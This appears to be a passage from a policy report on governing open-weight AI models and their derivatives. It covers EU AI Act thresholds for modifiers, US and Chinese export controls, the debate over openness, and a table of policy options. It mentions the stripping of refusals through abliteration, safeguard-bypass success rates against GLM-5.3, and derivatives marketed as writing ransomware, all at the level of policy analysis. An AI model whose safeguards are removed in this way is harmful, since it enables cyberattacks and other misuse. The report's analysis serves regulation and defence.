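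She would have to do 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so she would need 50,000 times as much text, or five trillion tokens. Researchers have changed a model's politics with a few hundred examples. Even Perplexity's 40,000 examples would come to only 80 million tokens if they averaged 2,000 each. Merging and abliteration involve no training, so the test hardly applies to them.

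Some developers don't publish how much computing they used. If a modifier can't estimate the figure, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The computing used by Heron's modifier would still be about 7,000 times below that.

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold, acknowledging that few current modifications might reach it. It made the threshold relative to avoid discouraging people from adapting small models. A modification on that scale would also use a lot of new data, and the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk. This reasoning suggests that developers of the most advanced models should anticipate smaller changes, such as the removal of refusals. The Commission also won't accept safeguards as an argument that a model poses no systemic risk.

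#### Exceptions and loose ends

Computing power is only an indication of whether a change is significant. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that other factors could also show this. Someone who strips the refusals from a model that can build cyberattacks has arguably changed its systemic risk, even though doing so takes very little computing power. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

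Orrick also notes that the guidelines leave open whether successive changes by the same modifier count together. The question matters little for ordinary fine-tuning, since Heron's modifier would have to repeat her work 50,000 times to reach the threshold.

Crossing the threshold adds few obligations. For most models, the new provider has to document only the change and the data used to make it. She wouldn't have to show that the model's opinions were acceptable to anyone. If she published her model as a hobby, she might not be a provider at all, because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

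Under the same guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties by hosting Heron-Free.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. A model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence requires large companies to ask for separate permission, which appears to rule out Llama 3.1. The licence can still include reasonable, proportionate restrictions for public safety, such as a ban on dangerous uses, but the Act gives developers no new way to make people who modify the model comply.

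In July 2026 the EU published amendments to the Act, which, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, simplified some requirements and gave companies more time to meet others. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission also planned to review its computing thresholds during 2026. There is no sign so far that either step has changed the one-third guide, which comes from the guidelines rather than the Act itself.

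### Products and enforcement in Europe

European law has more effect on finished products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think tank report, explains that someone whose modification creates a "high-risk" AI system may become its provider and take on many more duties. The category covers uses such as screening job applicants. A company that turned Heron-Free into a recruitment tool could therefore have to meet those duties, however little computing it had used.

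The amendments postponed those rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Another amendment, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. This ban depends on what a system produces rather than on who trained it or at what cost, so it could apply to derivatives far below the computing threshold. It is only days old, so nobody can yet tell how well it works.

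The Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

So far the Commission has relied mainly on talking to companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the Commission's plan to use formal powers when talks aren't enough. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No action against the maker of a derivative has become public. With so few staff, the Commission has good reason to start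 with large companies. An order to withdraw a model also wouldn't delete the copies on people's computers.

Chinese developers have kept more distance from the European system. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that none of China's main model developers signed. Yet European companies are using more Chinese models. Siemens, for example, is building Qwen into its product-design software. If Siemens offers a product built on Qwen, European regulators can deal with Siemens even if they have little influence over Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

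### American controls

The American government can stop a closed model far more easily than an open one. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later withdrew the requirement.

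A letter to Zhipu could not do the same to GLM-5.3. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Data centres are one candidate, because a model of GLM-5.3's size needs their hardware to run. Controls on data centres would not affect a small uncensored model running on a laptop.

An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary system for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that, according to three people familiar with the plan, it would exempt open-weight models. If so, the review leaves out the models whose safeguards no one can restore after release. The exemption has some logic, since the best open models were still behind the best American closed ones and a Chinese developer might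 not take part anyway. But government testers examined GLM-5.3 in September, and they could examine an American open model before its weights are released.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, wrote in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. That summer, Huang and other industry leaders published an open letter arguing that open weights give more people access to AI and spread leadership in the field across many companies, institutions and communities.

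A ban or licensing system could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. Weights are harder to classify, because training produces them and nobody can read them as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unresolved whether the amendment protects weights, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

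Those protections matter for values as well as safety. A rule against publishing models that can build cyberattacks would be easier to defend than one against models that criticise the government. If officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, they might use a safety rule to block political views they disliked.

### China's rules and a proposed change

China controls models mainly through the companies that offer them to the public. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI make providers responsible for what their services produce, and exempt research and development that isn't offered to people in China. A Chinese start-up that builds a chatbot on an uncensored version of Qwen therefore has to make it follow the content rules again, while someone running the same model in Poland doesn't. The measures still affect foreign users indirectly, because Alibaba and DeepSeek train their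 models with Chinese rules in mind.

Until recently, Chinese developers could publish weights abroad with few obstacles. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought this might soon change, because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the leading closed ones. In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI tools for cybersecurity. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, prohibits generating malicious code, restricts searches for software flaws, and requires companies to register certain exports in advance.

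If Beijing applied such controls to model weights, it could influence the supply of open models more than any Western law could. About half of new uncensored models start from a Chinese base model, as do many ordinary derivatives. But the proposal isn't final, and it couldn't recall weights already released, such as those of GLM-5.3. Because it concerns cyber capabilities, Chinese developers could presumably keep exporting models that reflect Beijing's position on Taiwan.

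### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of open weights worry most about concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing it the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The June export order gave them an example, when foreign companies lost access to a model because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Huxiu reports that French president Emmanuel Macron complained at that month's G7 summit about a switch that Washington could turn off overnight. A company with its own copy of a model doesn't face that risk.

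Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in after commercial models proved unusable for the task. The intruders had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, too many to review quickly by hand. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that the investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack data. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which depends on open models, but the incident still shows a need that the closed models did not meet.

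*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

Supporters of restriction can reply that a month is a short time and that attackers seldom reveal which model they used. Their best argument is that a release can't be undone. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models and can close an account, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy. Fasano and colleagues report that the bypass techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 in at least 64% of tests all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

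They can also argue that delay helps defenders. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, its earlier model with similar abilities, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived within about five months and, in Blanco's account of Anthropic's test, built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. A longer gap would have given defenders more time to fix flaws.

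Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their best arguments conflict less than their interests do, because the case for restriction depends on a few very capable models, while the case for openness applies to thousands of ordinary ones. Denying a Portuguese developer an 8-billion-parameter model would do little to prevent cyberattacks. Restricting models by capability makes more sense than treating all open weights alike.

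### What each option would have changed

The main proposals differ in whom they bind and how much they would interfere with legitimate modification. The table shows how each would apply to cases from this and earlier sections.

| Option | What it could have changed | Cost to legitimate adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shown how easily others could remove GLM-5.3's refusals | Low; some releases would come later |
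| Staged release | Given defenders more time before GLM-5.3's weights came out | A wait, possibly a long one |
| Filtering training data | Kept narrow expert knowledge, such as hazardous biology, out of a model | Researchers lose the knowledge too |
| Duties on hosts | Made Audnai's remaining models harder to find | High if hosts remove every uncensored model |
| Duties on deployers | Caught the refusals that returned in Perplexity's service | Testing costs, which are hardest on small companies |
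| Labels of origin | Told users which model a derivative came from and how its maker changed it | Low |
| Liability for misuse | Given victims someone to sue | Low for users' own crimes, very high if developers answer for every derivative |

Testing, staged release and filtering happen before outsiders have a copy, so they suit dangers that a single upload could spread. Zhipu could have afforded to test GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, since Anthropic's modification of the model cost about $4,400. But a test only helps if someone is prepared to act on a bad result. A government could require the developer to delay publication or limit access at first. Small models would rarely need a delay, so such a rule would hardly affect most people who adapt models.

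Testers could also ask models about politics. Using Ko's questions, they would have found before release that Qwen gives different answers about Taiwan in Simplified and Traditional characters. Publishing the results would be better than setting a pass mark, because a government that decided which answers passed would be choosing the model's political stances.

Filtering suits narrow bodies of fact, so it would probably have done little to limit GLM-5.3's ability to find and exploit software flaws. That ability draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

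Requiring hosts to explain their decisions would do less harm than requiring them to remove every uncensored model. If Hugging Face had been required to explain why one of Audnai's models broke the rules and another didn't, other uploaders could have learned what the rules allowed. A general ban would take away the abliterated models that researchers such as Fafuła study, and those that security teams and novelists use. It would affect attackers less, since they would need to find only one copy elsewhere.

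Duties on deployers, the companies that put a model into use, would help most with unintended changes. A rule requiring companies to test the version they serve, in the languages their customers use, could have caught the refusals in Perplexity's quantised R1 1776. It could also catch a Portuguese assistant that passes an English test but no longer refuses harmful requests in Portuguese. The rule can't reach people who run a model at home, but it would cover the schools, clinics and employers whose pupils, patients and staff can't easily choose another model.

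Labels are the easiest option, and the model cards on hosting platforms already partly serve this purpose. A better label would list every parent model, the method used, the level of compression, and any tests of what the model refuses and what stances it takes. Someone choosing a national model could then see that it began as a French one. However, labels depend on honest uploaders, so they would not stop fraud. Few people read them, so they would help a careful company much more than a casual user.

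Users who commit crimes with a model are already liable. Extending liability to the people who modify models makes most sense when they advertise a model for crime, as some makers of GLM-5.3 derivatives do by boasting that theirs writes working ransomware. A victim would still have to identify the person behind a pseudonym. Holding the original developer responsible for every derivative would be much easier, because companies such as Meta and Alibaba can be found and can pay damages. But they would probably stop publishing weights, and then the fraudster would lose his model, but so would the clinic, the religious school and the Portuguese developer.
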